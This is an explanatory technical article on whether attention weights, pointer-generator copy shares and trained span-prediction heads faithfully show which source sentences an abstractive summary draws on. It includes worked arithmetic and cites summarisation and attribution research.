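# Attention and span prediction as explanations of which source sentences a generated summary draws on

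## How a summariser reads its source, and what an explanation of it claims

Automatic summarisation condenses a document into a shorter text that keeps its main content. Extractive summarisers assemble the summary from passages of the source, usually whole sentences. Abstractive summarisers write new sentences, as people do. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) describes extraction as easier, because copying large chunks of the source ensures a basic level of grammar and accuracy, but notes that paraphrase and generalisation require new wording. Extraction also leaves no doubt about where a sentence came from. A reader who finds a surprising figure in an abstractive summary has to search the document for the sentence it came from, or trust the summary.

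The model can supply the missing link with little extra computation. While writing, it computes attention weights, numbers that tie each word of the summary to words of the source. Developers can also add a span-prediction head, an extra output layer trained to give the start and end, or the sentence number, of the source text behind a piece of summary. Both methods produce relevance labels, which are marks or scores meant to show which source sentences a given summary sentence came from. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2024) surveyed explainable summarisation in *Explainability Meets Text Summarization*. They found that the most common kind of explanation scored parts of the input by importance (8 of 17 papers), and that coloured highlighting was the most common way to show the result. It is much less clear whether the highlighted sentences are the ones the model used.

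### From source words to summary words

The summarisers in most of this work have two parts, an encoder and a decoder. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the version now in general use. Its encoder turns the *n* words of the source into *n* vectors, z₁ to zₙ, one for each word. (Models actually split text into tokens, which may be pieces of words, but "word" is used for both here.) Inside the encoder, every position takes in information from every other, so the vector for "it" can carry information about a ferry named in the previous sentence. This is called context mixing. As a result, the vector that the decoder uses at position *i* no longer describes word *i* alone.

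The decoder writes the summary one word at a time. At each step it takes the words it has already written, computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and adds one word to the summary. It draws on the source through cross-attention, which works as follows. From the summary so far, the decoder computes a query vector. It compares the query with a key vector computed from each zᵢ, and the comparison gives a score eᵢ. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

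aᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(eₙ))

The weights are positive and sum to one over the source. The decoder then multiplies each value vector vᵢ, also computed from zᵢ, by its weight aᵢ and adds the results to get c = a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ. The vector c helps determine the next word.

People understandably read the weights as an explanation. See and colleagues describe them as a probability distribution over the source words that tells the decoder where to look. In their example, a model writes "Germany beat Argentina 2-0" from an article that never uses the word "beat". To produce that word, the model may put its weight on "victorious" and "win", a connection that a search for matching words would miss. But the weights always sum to one, so softmax spreads a full unit of weight over the document even when the decoder could have guessed the next word from the summary so far.

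See and colleagues used an older type of network that has one set of attention weights per output word, whereas a Transformer has many. Each layer of a Transformer's decoder works on the output of the layer below and has several attention heads, which run in parallel with their own learned queries, keys and values. The original Transformer had six decoder layers of eight heads, so it produced 48 sets of cross-attention weights for every word it wrote. *BART* (Lewis, Liu and colleagues, 2019) applied a model of the same name to summarising. The large version of that model has twelve decoder layers, each of which attends to the encoder's final layer.

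In *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization*, Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019) studied a fairly small summariser, with four layers of eight heads and articles cut to 400 words. For a fifteen-word summary sentence, such a model computes 32 × 15 × 400 = 192,000 cross-attention weights. There is no obvious pattern to look for in these weights because, as Baan and colleagues point out, summarising lacks the plain alignment between input and output found in translation. In translation, for which researchers first designed attention, an output word usually has a counterpart in the input, and one can check whether the weights are concentrated on it.

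### Two datasets and a score

How hard it is to find the source of a summary sentence depends on how far the summary departs from the document's wording, and the two standard datasets differ sharply in this. CNN/DailyMail pairs news articles, averaging 781 words, with fairly extractive summaries of three or four sentences. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced XSum, which pairs each of 226,711 BBC articles with one highly abstractive sentence, the article's professionally written introduction. The usual score for summaries, introduced in *ROUGE* (2004), counts the words and word sequences that a machine's summary shares with human ones. Because ROUGE compares summaries only with other summaries, a high score is no evidence about where the content came from.

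Narayan and colleagues found that about 54% of the two-word sequences in CNN and DailyMail summaries do not occur in the article, against 83% in XSum. They also found that copying the opening of the article gets a ROUGE-1 score (the single-word version) of 29 on CNN and 41 on DailyMail, but 16 on XSum. Models trained on the two datasets reproduce this difference, and those trained on CNN/DailyMail copy even more than the dataset's own summaries do. *Source Identification in Abstractive Summarization* (Suhara and Alikaniotis, 2024) reports that only 19% of the two-word sequences in summaries by PEGASUS, another encoder–decoder model, were new when it had trained on CNN/DailyMail, against 74% for XSum. For most CNN/DailyMail sentences, then, a reader could find the source by looking for the same words. XSum is the harder case and the more useful test. One of its summaries says that "a man and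 a child" died on a beach in Portugal, while the article describes a middle-aged man and a young girl and gives the location in a different sentence.

### From word weights to sentence labels

Take an invented news item of five sentences:

1. The Skerra ferry stopped running on Monday after inspectors found cracks in its hull.
2. About 400 islanders use it to reach work and school.
3. The operator expects repairs to take six weeks.
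4. A smaller boat will carry foot passengers from Thursday.
5. Drivers will have to wait until the ferry returns.

A model summarises it in two sentences: (A) "Hull cracks have put the Skerra ferry out of service for six weeks." (B) "A replacement boat will take foot passengers but no cars." A table of relevance labels for this summary might look like this, again with invented numbers:

| Summary sentence | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
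|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

To get from word weights to such a table, one has to collapse the heads and layers, the words of the summary sentence, and the words of each source sentence. Start with a single output word, "cracks" in sentence A. Suppose one head puts 0.50 of its weight on "cracks" in source sentence 1, 0.20 on "hull", and 0.10 on the other words of that sentence, 0.80 in all, while a second head puts only 0.40 there. The average over the two heads is 0.60. Other words of A, such as "six" and "weeks", draw mainly on source sentence 3, and so the average over the whole of A comes down to the 0.50 in the table. In symbols, with w(x, y) for the weight on source word x at output word y, already averaged over heads and layers, and |Y| for the number of words in the summary sentence Y:

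score(s) = (1 / |Y|) × the sum of w(x, y) over all words x in source sentence s and all words y in Y

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, combine the words in this way, adding over the source sentence and averaging over the output, but they keep the heads separate and learn how much to rely on each, because heads differ a good deal. When a model answered a question about the length of a field goal, one head put high weights on the distances in the article and two others on seemingly unrelated text. Suhara and Alikaniotis average over all heads and layers, and also divide by the length of the source sentence, which removes the advantage long sentences have in a sum. A developer who wants marks instead of scores then picks a cut-off. At 0.25, summary sentence A gets source sentences 1 and 3, but at 0.40 it loses sentence 3, which is where "six weeks"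 comes from.

When the scores are sums, each row of the table adds up to one, even the row for a summary sentence whose content the document does not support.

Decoder-only language models have since replaced encoder–decoder models for most summarising. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) call them dominant in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, but in their comparison of models with up to about 8 billion parameters, encoder–decoder models did as well or better on various tasks after instruction tuning (further training on tasks phrased as instructions). A decoder-only model has no separate encoder. Source and summary form one sequence, and each token attends only to earlier context (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). The method above still works, but a summary word now divides its attention between the document, the user's instruction and the summary so far, so the document's share can be well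 below one.

### Support, influence and appearance

Source sentence 3 has a label of 0.30 for summary sentence A. That might mean that sentence 3 supports what A says, that it influenced the model, which would have written something else without it, or only that it looks relevant to a reader. All three are true in the ferry story, which makes them easy to confuse.

A second invented article, about a book festival in Edinburgh, shows how they differ. Its summary reads: "A book festival in Scotland's capital has drawn 40,000 visitors." One sentence of the article says that the organisers *expect* 40,000 visitors. Deleting it removes the number from the summary, so it influenced the model, but it does not support the claim that the visitors came. Another sentence mentions that Edinburgh is the capital of Scotland. It supports the summary, but the model learned that fact in training and writes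 "Scotland's capital" with or without the sentence. A third sentence says that rain kept visitors away from the festival in 2019. Highlighting it might satisfy a hurried reader because it shares the words "festival" and "visitors" with the summary, though it neither supports the summary nor influenced it.

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, give formal versions of support and influence. A corroborative attribution names sources that back up a piece of output. The test may be a word-for-word match, a valid paraphrase, or entailment, meaning that the output logically follows from the source. The same sources would corroborate a sentence even if a different model had written it. A contributive attribution names sources that influenced one particular model, judged by what would have happened without them. Worledge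 and colleagues define it formally only for training data, where they compare the model with one trained without the source. In an appendix, they suggest extending it to input text by leaving a passage out and seeing what the model writes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, apply contributive attribution to the sentences of a supplied document. They note that when a model misreads a fact, a corroborative method may find nothing to cite, while a contributive method would identify the misread sentence, which is what someone correcting the summary needs.

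Asking what would have happened without a source can mean asking how much less probable the original wording becomes, or whether the content changes. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a question about the moon's diameter with "3,475 kilometers". If it would answer "3,475,000 meters" without some source, that source affected the wording but not the claim. Similarly, a source sentence may shape a summary's phrasing without contributing any facts.

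Support without influence is common, at least where models write citations themselves. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) tested systems that answer questions from retrieved documents and found that up to 57% of the citations did not reflect real use of the cited document. They called this post-rationalisation, where the model answers from prior knowledge and attaches a document that fits. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added a control to an existing method and put the rate at roughly one citation in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. The rates are far apart and neither study concerns attention weights, but the findings are reason enough not to infer influence from support.

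Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They give the example of a separate component that learns to produce explanations from human-written ones. Its explanations will tend to be plausible, but nothing ensures that they are faithful. The same doubt applies to a span-prediction head trained on sentences that people picked out.

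They also hold that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Comparing an explanation with answers that people marked as correct has a similar flaw, since it favours explanations that match what the model *should* have done. For highlighted text, they describe a more direct test, which is to erase the highest-scoring parts and see whether the output changes. This measures influence, but a list of scores treats each part of the input as contributing independently. Summary sentence A fuses two source sentences, so the effect of one may depend on the presence of the other.

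Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to pass such tests in every case. An explanation simplifies the model, so the two will always differ on some inputs. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. They object, however, to the idea that attention is "inherently interpretable" and needs no testing. That idea is most plausible for summarisers with copy attention, where the weights also serve as the probabilities of copying each source word into the summary.

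## What copy attention guarantees and what it leaves out

In copy attention, the weight on a source word is itself part of that word's probability of coming next, whereas ordinary attention weights go through much more computation before they affect the next word. See and colleagues built the best-known design, the pointer-generator, to fix errors in their baseline model, which could write only the 50,000 words in its vocabulary. Given an article about Muhammadu Buhari's election as president of Nigeria, the baseline wrote "UNK UNK", its marker for unknown words, in place of his name. It also mishandled the rare word "thwart" and wrote that his administration would "destabilize nigeria's economy". A model that can copy words directly from the article can more easily get such details right.

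### The arithmetic of the last step

The pointer-generator computes one set of attention weights for each output word and uses it twice. As usual, the weights produce the vector c, and from c and the decoder's current state the model computes P_vocab, a probability for every word in the vocabulary. But the same weights also serve as the probabilities of copying each source word. A number between 0 and 1, called p_gen, sets the balance between generating and copying, and the model works it out afresh at every step from c, the decoder's state and the previous word. The probability of writing the word w is then

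P(w) = p_gen · P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) · (the sum of aᵢ over every source position i that holds w)

If a name is outside the vocabulary, P_vocab is zero and all its probability comes from copying. A word that does not occur in the article can only be generated from the vocabulary. The switch between generating and copying adds only 1,153 parameters to a model of about 21.5 million.

Since P(w) is a sum, anyone can work out how much each term put into it. Copying from position i contributes (1 − p_gen) · aᵢ if that position holds w, and nothing otherwise. The copy share of position i, meaning the fraction of the word's probability that came from copying there, is therefore

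share(i) = (1 − p_gen) · aᵢ / P(w)

The remainder, p_gen · P_vocab(w) / P(w), is the share from free generation, and all the shares add up to one. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Latent Alignment in Text Summarization by Generalizing the Pointer Generator*, take the same step using Bayes' theorem and call the result the posterior alignment.

Suppose the model is about to write "harbour", a word that occurs in sentences 2 and 7 of its source. Suppose also that p_gen is 0.4, the vocabulary probability of "harbour" is 0.05, and the attention weights on the word are 0.5 in sentence 2 and 0.2 in sentence 7.

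| Route to "harbour" | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Copying from sentence 2 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 68% |
| Copying from sentence 7 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 27% |
| Free generation | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 | 5% |
| P("harbour") | 0.44 | 100% |

These shares differ from the raw numbers that a developer might display. Although p_gen is 0.4, generation supplied only 5% of the probability of "harbour", because the vocabulary distribution gave the word a low probability. If it had given the word 0.9, P(w) would be 0.78 and the generator's share 46%, with p_gen and the attention weights unchanged. The attention weights also put 0.3 on other source words, which have no share in the probability of "harbour".

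The values in the table are exact, so for a copied word the shares faithfully explain the last step. Ordinary cross-attention allows no such division, because its weights affect the word only through c and the layers after it. Even for a copied word, though, the shares do not measure influence. Removing the term for sentence 2 and leaving everything else fixed lowers P(w) from 0.44 to 0.14. Deleting sentence 2 from the document would have a different effect, because the remaining attention weights would have to sum to one again. If they kept their proportions, and sentence 2 had held no other weight, the weight on sentence 7 would double to 0.4 and P(w) would be 0.26. In a real model, the encoder's vectors, p_gen and P_vocab would also change.

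### What happens before the last step

The calculation takes the weight of 0.5 on sentence 2 as given. The model computed that weight by comparing its own state with the encoder's vector for that position, and the copy share doesn't show why the two matched.

Context mixing widens this gap. Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019), in *Do Transformer Attention Heads Provide Transparency in Abstractive Summarization?*, point out that there is no proof that the encoder's vector at a given position still represents the word at that position. Copying avoids part of the problem, since the output is the word at position i, whatever its vector contains. But the reason for choosing that word may lie elsewhere in the document. Suppose a pointer-generator summarising the ferry story writes "A replacement boat will take foot passengers but no cars", copying "boat" from source sentence 4. The boat matters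 only because the ferry has stopped running, a fact from sentence 1 that the encoder may have blended into the vector for "boat". Sentence 4 would still get the whole copy share. Some information also bypasses attention, because the decoder in See and colleagues' model starts from the encoder's final state.

*Bottom-Up Abstractive Summarization* (Gehrmann, Deng and Rush, 2018) describes a summariser that reads words it cannot copy. The researchers trained a separate tagger to pick out the source words most likely to belong in a summary. During generation, they set the copy weight of every other word to zero and rescaled the rest. The encoder still read the whole article, and the decoder could still generate a blocked word from its vocabulary. Blocked words therefore had a copy share of exactly zero, whatever they had contributed to the encoder's vectors. They probably contributed a good deal,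 because performance dropped drastically when the researchers trained summarisers on the tagger's selection alone. The researchers concluded that the system needs the full document, though part of the drop may have occurred because the selected words made choppy, ungrammatical text.

Copy shares give no source position for words that the model did not copy. In its summary of a report on a tennis match, See and colleagues' model wrote that Andy Murray "defeated" Dominic Thiem, and gave the score. Copy shares link the names and the score to the article, but not the verb that identifies the winner, because "defeated" is the model's own word.

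Generated words can also reverse the meaning of the text around them. Weber, Shekhar and colleagues (2018), in *Controlling Decoding for More Abstractive Summaries with Copy-Based Networks*, made a pointer-generator copy less by penalising candidate summaries with a low average p_gen. In one resulting summary, photographs of detainees "may have been made public right away", but according to the article they won't be. The phrase "made public right away" would lead a reader to the right source sentence, but that sentence contradicts the summary.

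A developer who wants a label for every word can divide the generator's share among the source words in proportion to attention, but this division is an assumption that has no more support than ordinary attention labels do.

### Repeated words and the coverage loss

A plain text search would also find any copied word. Copy attention can add a choice between several occurrences of the word, but the formula helps least with this choice because P(w) depends only on the total attention over all positions that hold w. Whether the weights on two occurrences of "harbour" are 0.5 and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, or 0.35 each, the copying term is 0.42. Training the model to predict the right word therefore doesn't directly train it to attend to the right occurrence. See and colleagues summed over occurrences because they had noticed that the model often copies a word while attending to several of them.

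A similar weakness can produce false summaries. *Improving generation quality of pointer networks via guided attention* (Chawla, Krishna and Srinivasan, 2019) describes "shunting", in which attention leaves one sentence midway and continues in another, usually one that shares a word or phrase with it. The paper's model began copying a sentence about an announcement "in louisville, kentucky," and after the comma continued with "the shadow of michael brown", from a passage about Ferguson, Missouri. The summary therefore placed the aftermath of a police shooting in the wrong state. The sentence would be wrong even if the copy shares for those words were perfectly accurate. At least two of the three annotators found factual errors in 8 of 100 summaries.

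Chawla and colleagues suspect that the encoder gives repeated words nearly identical vectors, though they inferred this from the basic scoring formula and did not compare the vectors. In that formula, only the decoder's state changes from one output word to the next, so two positions with the same vector must get the same weight at every step. If they are right, two occurrences of a name would get about equal weight, even when only one of the sentences contains the fact in the summary.

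See and colleagues added a mechanism called coverage, which does separate the occurrences, but for an unrelated reason. Their first pointer-generator kept repeating itself. To stop this, they had the model keep a running total, covᵢ, of the attention that each source position had already received. The total enters the attention scores, and an extra term in training, the coverage loss, penalises going back to the same place:

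coverage loss = the sum of min(aᵢ, covᵢ) over all source positions i

If the summary uses "harbour" a second time, the word's position in sentence 2 already has a running total of 0.5 from the first use, and its position in sentence 7 has a total of 0.2. Repeating the same weights gives a penalty of 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Swapping them lowers the penalty to 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, and the copying term stays the same as long as p_gen does. Training therefore favours the swap, which makes sentence 7 appear to be the main source for the second mention, even if both mentions draw on sentence 2.

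Coverage almost eliminated repetition after 3,000 further training steps, about 1% of the total. Gehrmann and colleagues got similar ROUGE scores without retraining by penalising any candidate summary that directs more than 1.0 of attention in total at one source word. Their penalty changes which summary is selected but not the attention weights behind any given summary, so it is the safer choice for someone who wants to derive labels from those weights.

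### When the model copies

p_gen determines how much of a summary the copy shares cover. In See and colleagues' training runs on CNN/DailyMail, its average rose from about 0.30 to about 0.53, but at test time it was 0.17. They attribute the gap to the model seeing the human summary word by word in training but only its own words at test time. Others who ran the released model got slightly higher averages. Weber and colleagues measured 0.24 with coverage and 0.26 without it on 500 articles, and Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured 0.204 in *To Point or Not to Point*. All of these test averages mean that the model mostly copies. It reproduced whole article sentences 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the human summaries.

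Wilber and colleagues also found that a word's grammatical category explained 59% of the variation in p_gen. Currency signs and proper nouns were among the words that leaned most towards copying, and numbers also leaned that way. This helps with labels, since readers are likely to check names and figures. The model used generation to join and cut sentences. The average p_gen was 0.915 at the ends of sentences, and 92% of all tokens with a p_gen above 0.95 were sentence-final punctuation.

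The model may still be following the source when p_gen is high. Of the five-word sequences that ended in sentence-final punctuation, 52% also appeared in the article. The generator often supplied the next word of a phrase the model was already copying. p_gen also tended to fall as the vocabulary distribution became less certain, so a high p_gen may only mean that the next word was easy to guess.

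Wilber and colleagues tested the model with less copying by replacing p_gen with p_min + (1 − p_min) · p_gen, so that a p_min of 0.5 halves the weight on copying and a p_min of 1 removes it. One article said that the footballer Raheem Sterling was not ready to sign a new contract and had scored six goals that season. With half the copying weight, the summary still included both facts in almost the same words. With a quarter of it, "contract" became "deal", and the summary included a made-up count of three goals as well as the correct six. Without any copying, the summary opened with a match between the two Manchester clubs and never named Sterling, even though the article still reached the generator through c. Wilber and colleagues show only a handful of such articles, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

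By contrast, the pointer-generator that Wilber and colleagues trained on XSum mostly generated words rather than copying them. Its average p_gen was 0.828, and it copied little besides proper names and parts of quotations. Copy attention is therefore least informative for the summaries whose sources readers most need help finding.

### Letting the pointer edit

Shen and colleagues tried to extend the pointer to paraphrase. In the standard formula, a source position earns credit only if it holds exactly the word that the model writes, so "closure" gets nothing for "closes". They replaced this all-or-nothing rule with δ(w | xᵢ), the probability of turning the source word xᵢ into w:

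P(w) = p_gen · P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) · (the sum of aᵢ · δ(w | xᵢ) over all source positions i)

To compute δ, the model takes the vector for the word xᵢ, adds a second vector for the intended change (from noun to verb, say), and compares the result with every word in the vocabulary. The copy share becomes (1 − p_gen) · aᵢ · δ(w | xᵢ) / P(w), which now covers changes of tense and number and some synonyms. In one XSum article, for example, the model pointed at "girl" and wrote "child".

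The wider reach weakens the guarantee because the vector for the change depends on the decoder's state and the encoder's vector at position i, both of which can carry information from other sentences. When Shen and colleagues left out the source word's own vector and predicted the new word from only the decoder's state and the encoder's vector, the alignment became poor. Keeping the source word's vector in the sum ties the pointer to that word to a degree, whereas a standard pointer can only output the word it points at.

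They tested the alignment on 100 pairs of source text and human-written summary from DUC 2004, an older set of news summaries. They marked by hand which source word or phrase each summary word came from and left out summary words that had no counterpart in the source. A model's alignment counted as correct when its top-ranked source word matched the marking.

| Model | Hits by raw attention | Hits by posterior alignment |
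|---|---|---|
| Plain attention | 36.1% | – |
| Standard pointer-generator | 43.5% | 51.2% |
| Editing pointer | 53.3% | 62.8% |

Converting raw attention to posterior alignment adds 8 to 10 points and requires only division by P(w), with no retraining. That is a good argument for showing shares instead of weights. Even so, the standard pointer-generator disagreed with the markings on nearly half the words. This does not make its shares unfaithful, since the markings record what people took to be the source. The test was also easier in one respect than finding a sentence in a long article, because the models had been trained on very short sources. Their training data, Gigaword, pairs the first sentence of a news story with its headline.

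Editing did not close the gap on XSum either. More than 60% of output words came through the pointer on CNN/DailyMail and Gigaword, but fewer than 40% on XSum, where many words condense several parts of the article. The pointer also handles one word at a time, which is apparently why it turned "death row" into "deaths row". *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) calls this restriction a major drawback and suggests that phrases or spans are often more natural to align.

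### Copy heads in Transformers, and what came next

In a Transformer, a designer has to choose which cross-attention heads to use for copying. Gehrmann and colleagues chose one at random for their CopyTransformer. That head's weights go directly into P(w), so training turns it into a copying head. With the same coverage penalty, the CopyTransformer scored 39.25 on ROUGE-1, against 39.12 for a pointer-generator.

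The copy-share formula applies only to the copy head. Baan and colleagues studied a CopyTransformer summariser with 32 cross-attention heads, and the copy head was the only one whose removal significantly changed ROUGE-1. Averaging over all the heads would mix the copy head's weights, which have an exact meaning, with 31 sets of weights that don't.

Some models learn a separate set of weights for copying. OpenNMT's *Summarization CNN/DM*, a guide to the software behind the CopyTransformer, lists an option that reuses the standard attention for copying. Without it, the model learns an additional attention only for copying, and the copy weights are then not direct evidence of what the decoder attended to when generating its other words. The guide's settings turn reuse on for the older kind of network but do not mention it for the Transformer, so a developer should check the code to see which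 weights the model uses for copying.

All of these systems are historical. Later encoder–decoder summarisers, such as BART and PEGASUS, have no copying term, and neither do the usual decoder-only language models. Shen and colleagues' results show one reason. When they split rare words into pieces, so that no word was unknown, the pointer-generator scored 40.03 on ROUGE-1 for CNN/DailyMail and plain attention scored 39.79. They concluded that a plain model can learn most copying by itself. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports that pointer networks largely fell out of favour as self-attention spread, and that today's language models use many ordinary attention heads for copying. In these models, a copied word comes from the same vocabulary distribution as every other word, so there is no separate copying term to divide by P(w).

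A few researchers have brought the copying term back. *LargePiG* (2024) builds one from a language model's existing attention by averaging the heads, keeping the weights on the source document and rescaling them to sum to one. *Copy-Paste Language Models* adds a new copying head beside the usual output layer, mainly to make models better at copying. Where attention weights enter the output probability directly, one can calculate copy shares as before, with the same limits. But not every model described as having a pointer works this way. *Multi-level Encoder with Global Topic for Task-oriented Dialogue Summarization* (2026) presents a pointer decoder that multiplies its averaged attention by two other learned quantities before adding it to the output, so the attention weights alone do not determine the shares.

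## Heads trained to point at source spans

See and colleagues' pointer copies one word at a time, and when a word appears more than once in the source, training does not favour the right occurrence. To show the source sentences for each summary sentence, a developer can instead train a model to point at longer passages. What such a pointer reveals depends on how it is connected to the writing. In span copying, the model inserts the passage it points at into the summary, so a different choice would produce different text. A side head points at the source while the decoder writes the summary as usual. A select-then-write model first picks out passages, and a second component then turns them into a summary.

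### Copying whole spans

In *Sequential Copying Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2018) trained a model to shorten the first sentence of a news story into a headline. About 28% of the words in their training headlines belonged to copied phrases of two words or more. A model that decides word by word whether to copy can lose part of such a phrase. Their model copied "guyana 's president cheddi jagan" in one step, while a word-by-word copier left out "cheddi".

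At each step, the model computes a probability of copying, p_copy. To find where a copied span starts, it compares a query vector with the encoder's vector at every source position and applies softmax to the scores, just as attention does. The result is start(i), the probability that the span starts at position i. The model takes the most probable position as the start. It then updates the query with information about the start and repeats the calculation to get end(j), a second distribution over the same positions. The probability of copying the span from i to j is p_copy · start(i) · end(j). For a span whose correct start and end are i\* and j\*, training minimises

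loss = −log p_copy − log start(i\*) − log end(j\*)

If the three probabilities are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the span has a probability of 0.336 and a loss of 1.09. If the model gives the correct start a probability of only 0.1 instead of 0.7, the loss rises to 3.04. A developer can make the model point at whole sentences by replacing the start and end terms with a single softmax over sentence numbers.

Copy attention sums its weights over every occurrence of a word, but this loss rewards only one position. In *CopyNext*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2020) get a similarly exact record from a model that points at the first word of a span and then outputs a "copy next" symbol for each further word. They tested it on finding names nested inside longer names, a task for which annotators mark exact positions. It reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 86.7, against 83.5 for a version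 that pointed at every word separately. Summaries come without such marks, so if a phrase occurs twice in the source, someone has to decide before training which occurrence counts as correct.

Even an exact record of copying shows only how the model produced the text on this occasion. Panthaplackel, Allamanis and Brockschmidt (2020), in *Copy that! Editing Sequences by Copying Spans*, point out that a model can produce the same output by copying word by word, in pairs or in a single step, and they designed their training to favour long spans. A summariser might also have generated the same words from its vocabulary, and the summary might have read the same without the copied passage.

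Zhou and colleagues' model takes a single sentence as input, so it cannot show which sentence of a document mattered. Xiao and Carenini (2022), in *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency*, applied span copying to full documents, but only for named entities such as people and places. An off-the-shelf tool lists the entities in the source, and at each step their model, built on PEGASUS, outputs either a word from its vocabulary or an entity from the list. For an XSum article about a campaign to keep a statue in Portsmouth, PEGASUS alone placed the statue in Hampshire, the surrounding county, which the article doesn't mention. The version with entity copying wrote "Portsmouth". Across four datasets, the share of summary entities that also appear in the source rose by an average of 2.28 points.

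A copied name can still be used incorrectly. A variant of the model summarised the same article with a marine "marching across the Falklands during the Falklands War Memorial". The article mentions the memorial, but the sentence needs the name of an event. Copying also can't supply most of the entities in XSum's human summaries, because only about 40% of them appear in the article.

### Heads that run beside the writer

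A side head can use the same softmax and loss, but nothing it computes goes into the summary. It typically compares the decoder's vectors for a finished summary sentence with the encoder's vectors for each source sentence, then outputs a sentence number or the start and end of a span. Developers can add its loss to the ordinary summarising loss during training, which may change the vectors that the head and the decoder share. After training, however, someone could reset the head's weights so that it pointed every sentence of the ferry summary at source sentence 5, and the model would still write the same summary, whereas tampering with a span copier in this way would change the text.

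The design of these heads doesn't guarantee that their labels are faithful, but it doesn't make the labels wrong either. The head reads the vectors the decoder used to write the sentence. If those vectors contain information about where the content came from, the head could learn to recover it. Whether it does depends on the training labels. If they mark the source sentences that best match the summary, a head can score perfectly by comparing meanings, without learning anything about how the decoder worked.

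### Where the labels come from

Summary datasets don't record which source sentences the human writer used, so developers have to construct the labels. The method that takes the least work is a greedy search for overlapping words, which Mao, Wu and colleagues (2021) describe in *DYLE*. The search starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the source sentence that gives the set the highest average ROUGE score against the human summary.

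An invented article, published in February, shows how this can go wrong. Its fourth sentence is "The baths shut for good next month, councillors decided last night." Its ninth is "The town opened its swimming pool in March 1974." A journalist summarises the article as "The town will close its swimming pool in March." Sentence 4 supplies the closure and its date but shares only the word "the" with the summary, so its ROUGE-1 score is 0.10. Sentence 9 shares seven words and scores 0.78, so the search picks it. Adding sentence 4 afterwards would lower the score.

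Suppose the true source is sentence 4, but the search has labeled sentence 9 as the answer. A head that puts 0.8 of its probability on sentence 4 and 0.1 on sentence 9 has a loss of −log 0.1 = 2.30. Swapping the two probabilities lowers the loss to 0.22. Many such cases would train the head to favor similar wording over the true source. Such mislabeled cases should be rarer in CNN/DailyMail, whose summaries stay close to the article's wording, than in XSum. The search also tends to skip a sentence that repeats a fact it has already covered, and training then treats that sentence as a wrong answer.

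Proposition alignment matches individual statements instead of whole sentences. In "Hull cracks have put the Skerra ferry out of service for six weeks", it could link the stoppage to source sentence 1 and the six weeks to source sentence 3. SuperPAL, a model trained for this task, predicts whether two statements match, so it can match paraphrases that share few words. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, trained summarisers on alignments that software had extracted from older news summaries and tested them on a set that trained annotators had aligned.

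*ExplainMeetSum* (Kim, Cho and Na, 2023) relied entirely on people to annotate evidence in QMSum, a collection of 232 meeting transcripts with queries and human-written summaries that answer them. For every summary sentence, annotators selected the transcript sentences that explain it and labeled each as central or peripheral evidence. Central evidence contains the key information, in the same words or others, or directly supports what the summary says. Peripheral evidence introduces the subject, connects other pieces of evidence, or adds details that take a step of reasoning to match to the summary. On average, a summary sentence had 2.72 central and 1.22 peripheral evidence sentences. Annotating about 2,000 queries cost $40,000.

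Software also measured how similar the evidence was to the summary sentences, and a coordinator re-examined labels whose similarity was unusual for their type. This may have slightly biased the labels towards evidence worded like the summary, although in the case that Kim and colleagues describe in detail, the coordinator only moved a sentence from one kind of central evidence to another.

The human labels worked better for training. Kim and colleagues trained one extractor on greedy ROUGE labels and another on human-labelled central evidence, and had each pick 30 sentences per query. The extractor trained on ROUGE labels found 38% of the central evidence, and the one trained on human labels found 52%. The second extractor was also slightly better at finding the ROUGE-labelled sentences (45% against 41%). Summaries written from its selections scored 36.63 on ROUGE-1, against 35.93 for summaries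 written from the first extractor's. This difference is small, and some of it may be luck, because Kim and colleagues kept the best checkpoint from five runs.

But the annotators explained summaries written by people, so their labels cannot show which source sentences a model used. Neither can overlap labels or alignments. A head trained on any of these learns to identify the source sentences that support a summary, which is called corroborative attribution.

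Kim and colleagues' evidence extractor, which assigns transcript sentences to each sentence of a finished summary, is a clear case. It is a separate model, trained independently of the summariser. It reads a summary sentence, the query and a portion of the transcript, and scores each transcript sentence. It can therefore label a summary that no model wrote, and in the main test all the summaries were human ones:

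| Rule for choosing evidence | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sentence scoring above 0.9 | 53.9 | 52.4 | 48.6 |
| The five highest-scoring sentences | 37.8 | 62.9 | 43.2 |
| The ten highest-scoring sentences | 23.4 | 73.0 | 33.0 |
| Above 0.9, or the top five if none qualifies | 57.8 | 58.5 | 52.9 |

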